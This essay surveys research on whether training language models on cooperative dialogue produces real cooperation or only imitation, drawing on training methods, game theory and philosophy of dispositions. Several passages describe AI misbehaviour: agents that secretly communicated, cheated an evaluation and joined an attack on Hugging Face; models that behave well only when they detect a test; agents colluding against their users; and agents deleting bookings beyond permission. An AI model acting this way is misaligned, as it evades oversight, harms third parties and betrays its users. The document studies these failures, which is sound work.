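# How to tell a cooperative disposition from imitation in language models trained on dialogue

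## What training on cooperative conversations does to a model

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations, from which it learns manners as well as facts and format. If the assistant in the examples is considerate and keeps its word, the trained model will usually talk the same way. But it may not act that way, which matters now that companies let models negotiate, send email and change files with little supervision.

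Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations in which an assistant keeps agreements, shares credit and asks before acting on others' behalf. Conversations like these, chosen or written so that the assistant behaves cooperatively, would usually be called cooperative dialogue data. In one of them, a user wants to send a client figures that a colleague, Priya, worked out. The assistant drafts the email, credits the figures to Priya and asks whether she has agreed to release them. After training, the company tries the model on new conversations of the same sort and likes nearly every reply. It now wants to tell its customers that the model has become cooperative.

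### Where the conversations enter

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model starts from random settings and learns to predict the next token across a huge body of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to predict the assistant's words in example conversations. The company's 10,000 conversations would normally be used at this stage. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and is adjusted towards those that a grader scores highly. The grader can be a model that has learned human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check. Conversation data play a smaller part in RL because they supply only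 the user's message, and the model writes the reply.

Some developers add a stage before SFT. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining broadly as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data such as code. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, use the term alignment midtraining for a narrower practice that matters for conduct. Developers train the model on non-chat documents about facts, rules or motives that should influence its later behaviour. These are called synthetic documents because another model generates them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this method to teach models the content of a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, before any fine-tuning on conversations.

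Synthetic documents can also be used later, to fine-tune an existing model. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on machine-written news articles, policy briefs and forum threads about why people use chatbots. The company could therefore have trained its model on 10,000 articles about an assistant that keeps agreements, instead of 10,000 conversations in which the assistant keeps them. Results from training on descriptions of a behavior don't necessarily apply to training on examples of it.

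An influential early view held that fine-tuning on conversations changes little except style. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and human raters found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. If their proposal were the whole story, training on cooperative conversations would teach a model only to sound cooperative. But the raters judged the quality of written answers, and nobody tested whether the model would keep an agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about conduct either way.

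### What the training loss measures

SFT works by lowering a number called the loss. Let $x$ be everything in the conversation before the assistant's reply, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of that reply. For a single reply, the standard loss, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines it, comes to

$$-\log p(y_1 \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \;-\; \dots \;-\; \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

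Here $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual second token of the reply, given the conversation so far and the first token. The formula takes minus the log of each reply token's probability, given everything before it, and adds these values up over the reply. Training lowers the average of these sums over the set of conversations. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. If the model at first gives a high probability to the assistant sending the client's email straight away, the words in which the assistant asks about Priya add a lot to the sum, but they add very little after the model has trained on a few thousand examples of asking.

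Training counts only the assistant's words toward the loss. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 trained its plain chat version on every assistant turn and masked everything else. For the version that reasons before answering, they computed the loss on only one assistant turn at a time and split long conversations into as many as five training samples. If a dataset about keeping agreements has the assistant make a promise in its second turn and keep it in its sixth, the company should check that its recipe trains on both turns.

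Every term in the sum comes from a training conversation, so the company can't answer its question from the loss alone. Two models could give identical probabilities to every assistant token in all 10,000 conversations and still behave differently elsewhere. Model A might keep agreements wherever it makes them, while Model B keeps them in conversations that resemble the training set but breaks them whenever it is playing a game for points or has a tool that makes breaking them useful. Their losses would be identical because none of the training conversations includes such a game or tool. Testing them on new conversations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either. RL has the same limitation, since the grader's scores can't be used to tell apart two models that score equally in the training situations but behave differently elsewhere.

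Ordinary training can produce two models as different as B and its counterpart from the same examples. The clearest demonstration comes from Baines and colleagues, whose models worked as dispatchers choosing one of five ships for a trade route. One copy of a model, GLM-4.5-Air, first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, while another copy read documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then received the same kind of fine-tuning, on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive always picked the same ship. On new cases where the two motives disagreed, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose profit 92% of the time. Although this was nearly as many examples as the company used, they could not determine which motive a model followed, because both motives fit every example.

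Li and colleagues found a similar split using actual chat transcripts. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, while the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. After both copies were fine-tuned on the same transcripts about cheese, the first preferred cheaper items in art and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

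In those experiments the researchers planted the difference beforehand, but it can also arise by chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 copies of a small network on statements about the geography of 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on problems that mixed the two. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but peak accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Copies that never learned to solve the mixed problems did as well as the others on the kind they had practised. A small network trained on city coordinates is very different from a chat assistant. Still, the company probably did not pretrain its own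 model, and it cannot easily tell what the model acquired in pretraining.

Conduct outside training can still follow a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examined how far bad habits fine-tuned into a model in one domain show up in another. After training on medical questions, models' rates of unsafe answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions fell along roughly the same line across model families and sizes. Those models had presumably not first been given opposing documents, as Baines and colleagues' models were. A similar line between cooperative chat and, say, negotiation would be very useful to the company, but each pair of domains has its own line, and finding it requires measuring conduct in both domains.

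### Situations in which cooperation costs something

To tell A from B, then, one has to leave the training conversations. Many researchers go to social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, used a version for two teams with the following points for each round (Team 1's first):

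| | Team 2 cooperates | Team 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| **Team 1 defects** | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

If Team 2 cooperates, Team 1 gets 6 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Team 2 defects, Team 1 loses 3 by defecting and 6 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Team 1 in both cases, and the same holds for Team 2, so if both teams follow this reasoning, each ends up with −3 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

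When the game is repeated, a purely selfish player may cooperate for many rounds, because betraying a partner can end that partner's cooperation in later rounds. Hsing and colleagues ran ten rounds and multiplied the points by 3, 5 and 10 in rounds five, eight and ten. The last round is the hardest test, because betraying a cooperative opponent earns 60 points instead of 30 and the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate.

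Larger groups have the same problem. In a public goods game, one of seven dilemmas in *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026), players either keep what they have or put it into a common pool, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. If four players each start with one unit and the pool doubles, each ends up with 2 when all contribute. If one player holds back, that player ends up with 2.5 and the others with 1.5.

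The other main testing ground is agentic tasks, in which the model acts over several steps with tools such as email, files or code, instead of only answering. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this setup as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Suppose a user tells the company's model to get a meeting room for Friday, and another team has already booked the only suitable one. The model has permission to edit the calendar, so it can either write to that team and wait, or delete their booking and report success. In a chat about the situation, the model would very likely recommend writing to them. But when the model has to act, following that advice takes time and may leave the user without a room.

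### What the company would need to see

Additional pleasant conversations would add little. Even in conversation, a speaker can use cooperative wording without behaving cooperatively. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compared how far speakers adapted to one another from turn to turn in 15,881 dialogues between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. Hedging and softening were associated with more adaptation between people, but with less when the AI produced them. These are correlations in ChatGPT dialogues, not effects of training, but they are a good reason not to grade cooperation by tone.

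A record of the model's choices would help. It would show whether the model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when nothing in the prompt resembles the training conversations, and whether it leaves the other team's booking alone even when the user is in a hurry or nothing suggests that anyone will check. It would also show how much of this cooperation remains if the company later trains the model to close sales. A model that passed only some of these tests might be imitating a cooperative speaker, have a real habit confined to familiar settings, or cooperate only while doing so benefits it.

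Each result also needs a comparison with the parent model the company started from, because models differ considerably before anyone trains them for cooperation. In Hsing and colleagues' game, teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, while teams of unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B agents cooperated in 62% to 70%, depending on the story used to frame the game. If a company started from the LLaMA model and reported 70% cooperation, that result would not show that its training conversations had any effect.

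### What researchers have trained on so far

Few studies have fine-tuned a model on cooperative conversations between a person and an assistant, and none seems to have run several of these tests on the resulting model. Most of the evidence comes from related kinds of training.

Hsing and colleagues come closest in subject. They also used SFT, but on the reasoning and arguments of AI agents deciding a team's next move, generated by a larger model, Kimi-K2. From 10,000 simulated games, they kept the cases in which an agent chose to cooperate and gave principled reasons for it, and discarded those in which it reasoned in terms of retaliation. Their trained model had therefore practised the dilemma itself, which the company's model never did. It had also seen no examples of agents answering betrayal with betrayal, so one would expect it to cooperate unconditionally. *Aligning Large Language Model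 Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) likewise combines SFT with economic games and starts from preferences about payoffs rather than from ordinary conversation.

The dataset most similar in form is a set of advice chats built at Anthropic and described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In each chat, a user describes an ethically awkward situation and the assistant gives careful advice. The team then tested the model on tasks with tools, where the model itself faced the dilemma. The company is interested in this same shift from giving advice to acting, but the chats concern ethics in general, and the failures tested include blackmail and sabotage, which are much more serious than taking someone else's meeting room. *Open Character Training* (2025) also trains assistants to have a certain character, and checks whether it persists when the untrained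 model has written the first reply in a conversation. It tests how deep a persona goes, but not whether that persona cooperates.

Baines, Li and Kumar and their colleagues all used synthetic documents, and the first two groups then fine-tuned on examples. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximise a model's points against a cooperative opponent, which taught it to defect rather than cooperate, and then looked for selfishness in other tasks. Liu and colleagues compared 21 released models from seven families at successive stages of training but trained none themselves, so their "SFT" is whatever general material the developers used.

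A study of curated dialogue can easily end up testing only the behaviour it set out to teach, as a small experiment by an independent researcher did. The researcher fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on machine-written dialogues full of checking, clarifying and revising, hoping it would stay consistent when a user rephrased a question or insisted on a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 4, consistency rose from 1.23 to 1.63. A ready-made dataset that only gives the model a fixed identity did better, at 1.89, and the score for handling uncertainty fell from 1.10 to 0.93. The test prompts were all new, but the researcher had designed them to test the same conversational habits, and the model never had to play a game, use a tool or give anything up.

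## What separates a cooperative disposition from an imitation

In nearly every test conversation after training, the company's model credits Priya for her figures, asks before it acts and keeps its promises. At least four explanations fit these results, and they lead to different expectations about how the model will behave when it has to do something other than talk.

The model may have learned only a style, using considerate phrases more often but otherwise behaving as its parent model would. In a new game, it would send its partner friendlier messages and then defect as often as the parent. If cooperating meant giving up more, or if no one were watching, its choices would change exactly as the parent's would. Later training might make those choices worse without changing the pleasant tone, and the company would have trouble noticing.

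The model may instead have a context-bound habit. It cooperates only where the situation resembles the training conversations, so presentation matters more than stakes. It would probably respect the other team's booking if the user raised the matter in a chat about colleagues, but would be less likely to if it came across the booking as one line in a calendar file. Similarly, it might cooperate in a public goods game written as a story about a shared office budget, but not in the same game presented as a points table.

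Strategic cooperation lasts only as long as it benefits the model. The benefit could be approval, future returns from a partner or, for a model that acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, a high score in training. A model that cooperates strategically can do very well in an unfamiliar game if the game has many rounds and the partner can retaliate. It stops cooperating when it would lose more than it gains, and it cooperates less when it expects nobody to find out.

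The company hopes for a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to cooperate across different situations, even when this requires some sacrifice from the agent, and whether or not it is being watched. The agent's willingness to sacrifice can have limits. A person who hands in a wallet with 50 euros might keep one with five million, and few people would conclude that the first act was fake.

| | In a new game | At a higher cost | When unobserved | After further training |
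|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style only** | Chooses as its parent does | Changes as the parent does | Changes as the parent does | Tone and choices can drift apart |
| **Context-bound habit** | Cooperates more than the parent only if the game looks familiar | Little change in familiar settings | Little change in familiar settings | Fades mainly where the new training covers similar situations |
| **Strategic cooperation** | Cooperates if that pays | Stops once the cost exceeds the return | Cooperates less | Follows whatever now pays |
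| **Cooperative disposition** | Cooperates more than the parent | Declines gradually, from a higher level than the parent | About the same | Survives unrelated training, though opposing training may weaken it |

Several explanations predict the same result on some tests, so no single test can isolate one of them. A long game in which partners retaliate can't distinguish a strategic cooperator from a model with a cooperative disposition, and removing the observers can't distinguish a disposition from a habit. Different explanations may also fit the same model in different situations. It might have a robust disposition to keep explicit promises but only say that it values sharing credit.

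### The hypothesis that alignment is superficial

The style-only explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, an early view of fine-tuning that Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Their training examples were ordinary assistant answers. Three quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Only 13 examples showed the assistant fully or partly refusing a harmful request.

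Even so, the trained model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It did worse when the user had malicious intent, answering 6 of 10 prompts safely, and was more likely to answer unsafely when that intent was implicit. It might have learned to imitate refusals without learning their purpose, or it might simply have missed the hints, and 10 prompts are too few to tell.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) retested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on growing numbers of worked maths problems and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more. They also trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths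 problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%, but when GPT-4o judged which response was better, it chose the first copy's 84.4% of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, the judge favoured the more accurate copy. Still, a company that has one model grade another's transcripts for cooperativeness could end up rewarding conversational style in the same way.

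In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is shallow. They froze all the inner layers of an unaligned Llama 2 model and trained only an adjustment to its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained it to copy the outputs of the aligned chat version. In their tests, the adjustment removed all unsafe and toxic answers, as full alignment did, but it recovered only 58% of the chat version's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. In one example, the adjusted model set out a bakery bill as neatly as the chat version but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

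The aligned and unaligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, where the shallow adjustment reproduced the aligned model almost perfectly. This fits the safety result, because the opening words of a refusal largely determine the rest. Asking whether Priya has agreed might also need little more than a good opening. It's harder to see how a change to the last layer could make a model detect, fifteen steps into a task, that a calendar slot belongs to someone else. Chen and colleagues didn't test such behavior, so we can only guess where a shallow change would stop being enough.

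None of this settles whether training can change a model's values, because the hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, speak of models "adapted" to a task, where others would write "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help:

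$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score to reach, $\theta$ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $P_\theta$ the program running with access to those weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. The team studied maths, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph, could produce strong performance on some of these tasks.

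A short instruction can have large effects. "Keep every agreement" and "break any agreement that loses you points" each add only a few words to a prompt, and a capable model understands both from pretraining. Whichever one it follows could change thousands of its decisions. So training on cooperative conversations might add very little information to a model and still change what it does nearly everywhere. The more reasonable worry is that if a change takes little information to make, it may also take little to undo.

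### Finks, masks and dispositions with many triggers

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to have a disposition. On the simplest account, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a condition if, and only if, it would respond that way if the condition came about. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Gilbert Ryle endorsed this simple conditional analysis in 1949, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). The analysis makes testing look easy. To learn whether a model is disposed to leave another team's booking alone when the user is in a hurry, a tester would only have to put it in that situation and see whether it does.

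In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis involving a machine called an electro-fink. The machine is connected to a dead wire and makes it live whenever it detects that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is actually dead. Software can similarly make a model seem to have a disposition it lacks. Suppose the company's harness inserts a reminder about other teams' bookings whenever the model opens the calendar. The model will appear considerate in every test run through that harness, but it may behave differently when a customer connects it to another one.

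The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a similar case in which a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to protect it with a spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but it is an exact duplicate of the other, fragile glasses from its production line, and Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. On the repaired analysis, a glass is therefore fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, if the glass kept it for long enough, would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. In a language model, the natural place to look for such a property is the weights. On this view, the considerate handling of the calendar should be credited to the harness.

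Lewis also remarks that dispositions come and go, as when glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. This matters for the last column of the table above. If the company trains its model to close sales and the cooperation disappears, the model may have had a real cooperative disposition until the new training removed it. The disappearance is therefore at best weak evidence that the disposition never existed, although surviving later training is evidence that a disposition is firmly fixed.

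Other interference changes the outcome but not the disposition. Packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile, which philosophers call a mask. In Lewis's example of a mimic, a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile breaks after being struck because someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewis's repair needs additions to handle masks and mimics.

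Tests of models can produce errors that hide cooperation and errors that mimic it. A small model that misreads a payoff table may defect by mistake, which masks any cooperative tendency it has. A model that favours whichever option comes first will seem cooperative whenever "cooperate" is listed first. Changing the order of the options will expose this bias.

Ryle observed that some dispositions show themselves in countless ways, a point that matters for cooperation. His example was Jane Austen, who couldn't convey a heroine's particular pride by naming one kind of act and had to show how she acted, spoke, thought and felt in many situations. In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) develops this point into a dilemma. If fragility means breaking when struck by a hammer, a glass that shatters on the floor hasn't shown its fragility. But if it means breaking under any kind of stress, a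 fragile vase that survives a change of temperature is a counterexample. Even a single kind of stress varies in degree, since one can strike a glass with more or less force.

A study can define cooperation too narrowly or too broadly. Equating it with one move in the prisoner's dilemma excludes acts such as giving someone credit for their work. If the definition requires every considerate act, a single curt email refutes the claim that a model is cooperative. Studies can also differ in how much a model gains by defecting, such as 6 points or 60.

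David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed counting cases instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the situations that fit the description, and a higher proportion means it has more of the disposition. This suits language models well, because the company can put its model and the parent through the same 200 situations and compare the totals. If the trained model cooperates in 150 of them and the 50 failures are scattered, it looks like a model with a moderately strong disposition, but strategic cooperation is the better explanation if the failures are exactly the 50 situations in which nobody could have found out.

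### Whether people have such traits

Expecting a model to cooperate consistently across situations may hold it to a higher standard than people meet. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie and pocket small coins. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another. The average correlation between two of the tests was only about 0.23, so a child's result on one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that personality traits in general are little more consistent, with correlations between behavior in different situations seldom above 0.3. The philosopher John Doris concluded in 2002 that people mostly have local traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of exam, rather than general honesty.

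Defenders of traits answer that a single test is a poor measure and an average is a much better one. If $n$ tests have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the standard formula for the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With ten tests and $r = 0.23$, this comes to 0.75. So a child's average over ten occasions could predict the average over ten similar ones fairly well, even though one occasion predicts another poorly.

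Doris's local traits closely resemble context-bound habits, and averaging doesn't remove the problem they pose for the company. A model with an excellent average can still lose the company a client in the one kind of situation where it doesn't cooperate. People are inconsistent too, but that doesn't excuse the model, since a customer who lets it edit calendars needs to know how it treats calendars. The psychologists could not make the children forget the previous test, but the company can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change one detail at a time.

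### Whether behaviour could prove a disposition

A sceptic might say that even a thousand runs won't do. The argument is short:

1. A disposition concerns what a model would do in situations beyond those anyone has observed, including some that will never arise.
2. Any record of behaviour covers a finite number of situations.
3. For every such record, some other explanation fits equally well. The model might, for instance, cooperate only in situations that it takes to be tests.
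4. A record that fits two explanations equally well proves neither.
5. So no record of behaviour proves that a model has a cooperative disposition.

Tests can't prove that a model has a cooperative disposition, but by the same reasoning nobody can prove that an unbroken glass is fragile or a friend is loyal. People normally settle for good evidence, and explanations that fit a record equally well needn't be equally likely. A model could cooperate in the 500 situations on a test list and nowhere else, but ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce one. A much more serious possibility is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, because graders reward good behaviour only where they look. Adding more tests of the same recognisable kind does nothing to rule out that possibility.

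The sceptic may also be thinking of a disposition as a hidden motive, with behaviour as its outward sign. A reply in Ryle's spirit is that there is no hidden motive, and being cooperative just is acting in certain ways across a range of possible situations. *Dispositions* (Mumford, 1998) describes belief similarly, as being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. If two models would do the same thing in every possible situation, whether or not they are watched and whether cooperating is easy or hard, then nothing further could make one of them insincere.

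This reply is largely right. It removes the need to observe sincerity directly, but it still doesn't provide proof, because the pattern includes situations nobody has tried and the tester only ever sees a sample. The best sample includes situations in which the four explanations predict different behavior. Someone who sides with Lewis would add that conduct under one set of conditions isn't enough, because a fragile glass protected by a sorcerer survives a blow just as a tough glass does. To tell them apart, the tester has to send the sorcerer away. For the company, that means testing the model without the harness's reminders to be considerate.

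### The role-play view

A more radical doubt is that a chatbot's apparent character is only a part it is playing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this could happen. A model trained to continue text receives a description of a helpful assistant and the start of a conversation, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. The training text also contains many novels, scripts and interviews, so a different conversation can lead the model to play a rejected lover or a rogue AI.

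The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object will end by naming one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. In their view, a chatbot has no authentic voice underneath and is "role-play all the way down". The company's model would then be cooperative only in the sense that its usual character is, and a user who steered the conversation towards a story about ruthless traders might meet a different character.

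Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they consider it unclear how well the metaphor survives fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The company can measure how firmly a fine-tuned model keeps to one character by regenerating the same reply many times. If the model faces the same choice about the booking 100 times and writes to the other team in 98, it is holding to its character much more firmly than the chatbot held to its object. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that role-played actions have real consequences once an agent can send email or use a bank account. Similarly, the other team still loses its meeting room if the model was only playing an inconsiderate assistant.

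Philosophers disagree about which mental states to attribute to these systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) claims that language agents have beliefs and desires on all viable theories that ground these states purely in dispositions, or in how well attributing them makes sense of behaviour. A critic could reply that these theories are too permissive, since some versions might also attribute beliefs to thermometers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They think conduct in games is suggestive but not decisive.

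In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that users are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each bound to the memory of one conversation. If that is right, the company is asking how many of the thousands of quasi-agents its model produces will keep an agreement, including one that a different quasi-agent made last week.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. This makes it hard to tell whether a prompt has changed what a model believes or only led it to play a role. For example, a model may play a competitive character in a game about two rival firms, but a cooperative one when the same game is about two villages sharing a well. If the model cooperates in only one version, the result mostly reflects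 the story rather than the model's disposition.

### Cooperation with whom?

The definition of a cooperative disposition doesn't specify the partner, and some partners are exploiters. In Hsing and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which has higher stakes in some rounds, a model that always cooperates with a team that always defects finishes on −150 points, and the other team on 150. If the model instead defects from the second round on, it finishes on −78 and the other team on −66. The unconditional cooperator meets the definition, since it cooperates even when it loses many points and would do so unwatched. But such a model may not be desirable, because it rewards exploitation, and in practice the losses would probably fall on its user.

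A conditional cooperator cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who exploit it. Its overall cooperation rate can make it look worse than an unconditional cooperator and much like a strategic model, which also stops after a betrayal. One way to tell the conditional cooperator from the strategic model is a single round in which the partner moves first and cooperates, and the two will never meet again. The model can then take 6 points by defecting or 3 by cooperating. A conditional cooperator returns the partner's cooperation and takes 3. A purely strategic model takes 6 because it has nothing further to gain from cooperating, as in the last round of a longer game.

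An actor might play a considerate colleague for thirty years, at work and at home, without ever dropping the part, and give up promotions because the part requires it. If a disposition is a pattern of conduct, the actor has become considerate. Lewis's analysis plausibly gives the same result, because the actor's resolve to stay in the part is a property that would cause considerate acts. The case seems hard only because we expect the actor to drop the part in some situation. If that could happen, the actor's pattern of conduct differs from a considerate person's.

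The obvious way to test whether a model's cooperation is only imitation is to give it an uncooperative role. A model that writes a convincing traitor for a user's novel is still cooperating with the user. But if it deletes a real booking because a prompt told it to play a ruthless assistant, its cooperation depended on the role it was given.

The most awkward case is a real one, from a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026 with AI agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the independent evaluator METR and of Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and helped one another, mostly to cheat the evaluation. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the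 evaluation scored them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

That is an impressive display of cooperation if we consider only that the agents made sacrifices in unfamiliar circumstances, but those sacrifices may have been small. METR found that recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter urged an agent to volunteer by arguing that it had no score left to lose. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Strategic cooperation therefore explains much of the behaviour, but it doesn't easily explain why an agent with nothing left to gain would volunteer. The investigation did not cover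 how training had produced the behaviour.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were still working against the people who had set their tasks, and against a third party. The company could face a milder version of this if its model and another firm's scheduling agent agreed to protect each other's bookings from their own users. A scorer who counted only kept agreements would give both agents full marks.

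## Whether a model's account of itself predicts its conduct

The company could start by asking its model whether it keeps agreements. It could also give the model a personality questionnaire, have it rank its values, let it make promises before a game, or read the reasoning it writes before acting. These methods take little effort, but they all rely on the model's own account of what it is like or what it will do. Such accounts are often informative when they come from people. They are less informative when they come from a model trained on conversations, because training changes the model's account of itself more directly than it changes anything else.

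### Why the words change first

SFT makes the assistant's words in the training conversations more probable. In the company's 10,000 conversations, those words include many statements of intention, such as an offer to check with Priya before sending her figures. If a user asks the trained model whether it would delete another team's booking, the considerate answer closely resembles sentences in those conversations. The training set contains nothing like the tool call that deletes the booking, so training won't necessarily make the model less likely to issue that call.

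Written reasoning can have the same problem. Hsing and colleagues trained their model on agents who gave principled reasons for cooperating, so one would expect it to give such reasons in later games whatever else had changed.

How far an answer should move the company depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Comparing a cooperative disposition with a learned style, Bayes' rule gives

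$$\frac{P(\text{disposition} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{style} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{disposition})}{P(\text{style})} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{disposition})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{style})}$$

Suppose a model with the disposition would say 99% of the time that it keeps agreements, and a model with only the style would say so 95% of the time. If the company thought these two explanations equally likely and considered no others, hearing the model say that it keeps agreements would raise the company's confidence in the disposition from 50% to 51%. Hearing it say that it breaks them would lower that confidence to about 17%, because a model with only the style is five times as likely to give that answer. Both good and bad conduct can be informative. If a model with the disposition would spare the booking 80% of the time when the user is in a hurry, and a model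 with only the style would do so 40% of the time, seeing the booking spared once would raise confidence from 50% to 67%.

### Questionnaires and choices

Ordinary assistant training changes how models describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave standard personality questionnaires to six open models before and after their developers turned them into assistants. The assistant versions rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. The developers had used general training material rather than cooperative dialogue. Still, a company that gave its model such a questionnaire before and after training it on cooperative dialogue might see a similar rise in agreeableness and mistake it for success.

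The team then compared the self-ratings of 12 assistant models with their behaviour in tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

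Prompting the models to be agreeable changed their self-ratings far more than their behaviour. The researchers tried to distinguish prompted runs from ordinary ones, using either one measure at a time or all the self-ratings together. Self-rated agreeableness separated them easily, with regression coefficients between about 3.6 and 4.4 across three versions of the prompt. The coefficients for sycophantic behaviour ranged from −0.05 to 0.32.

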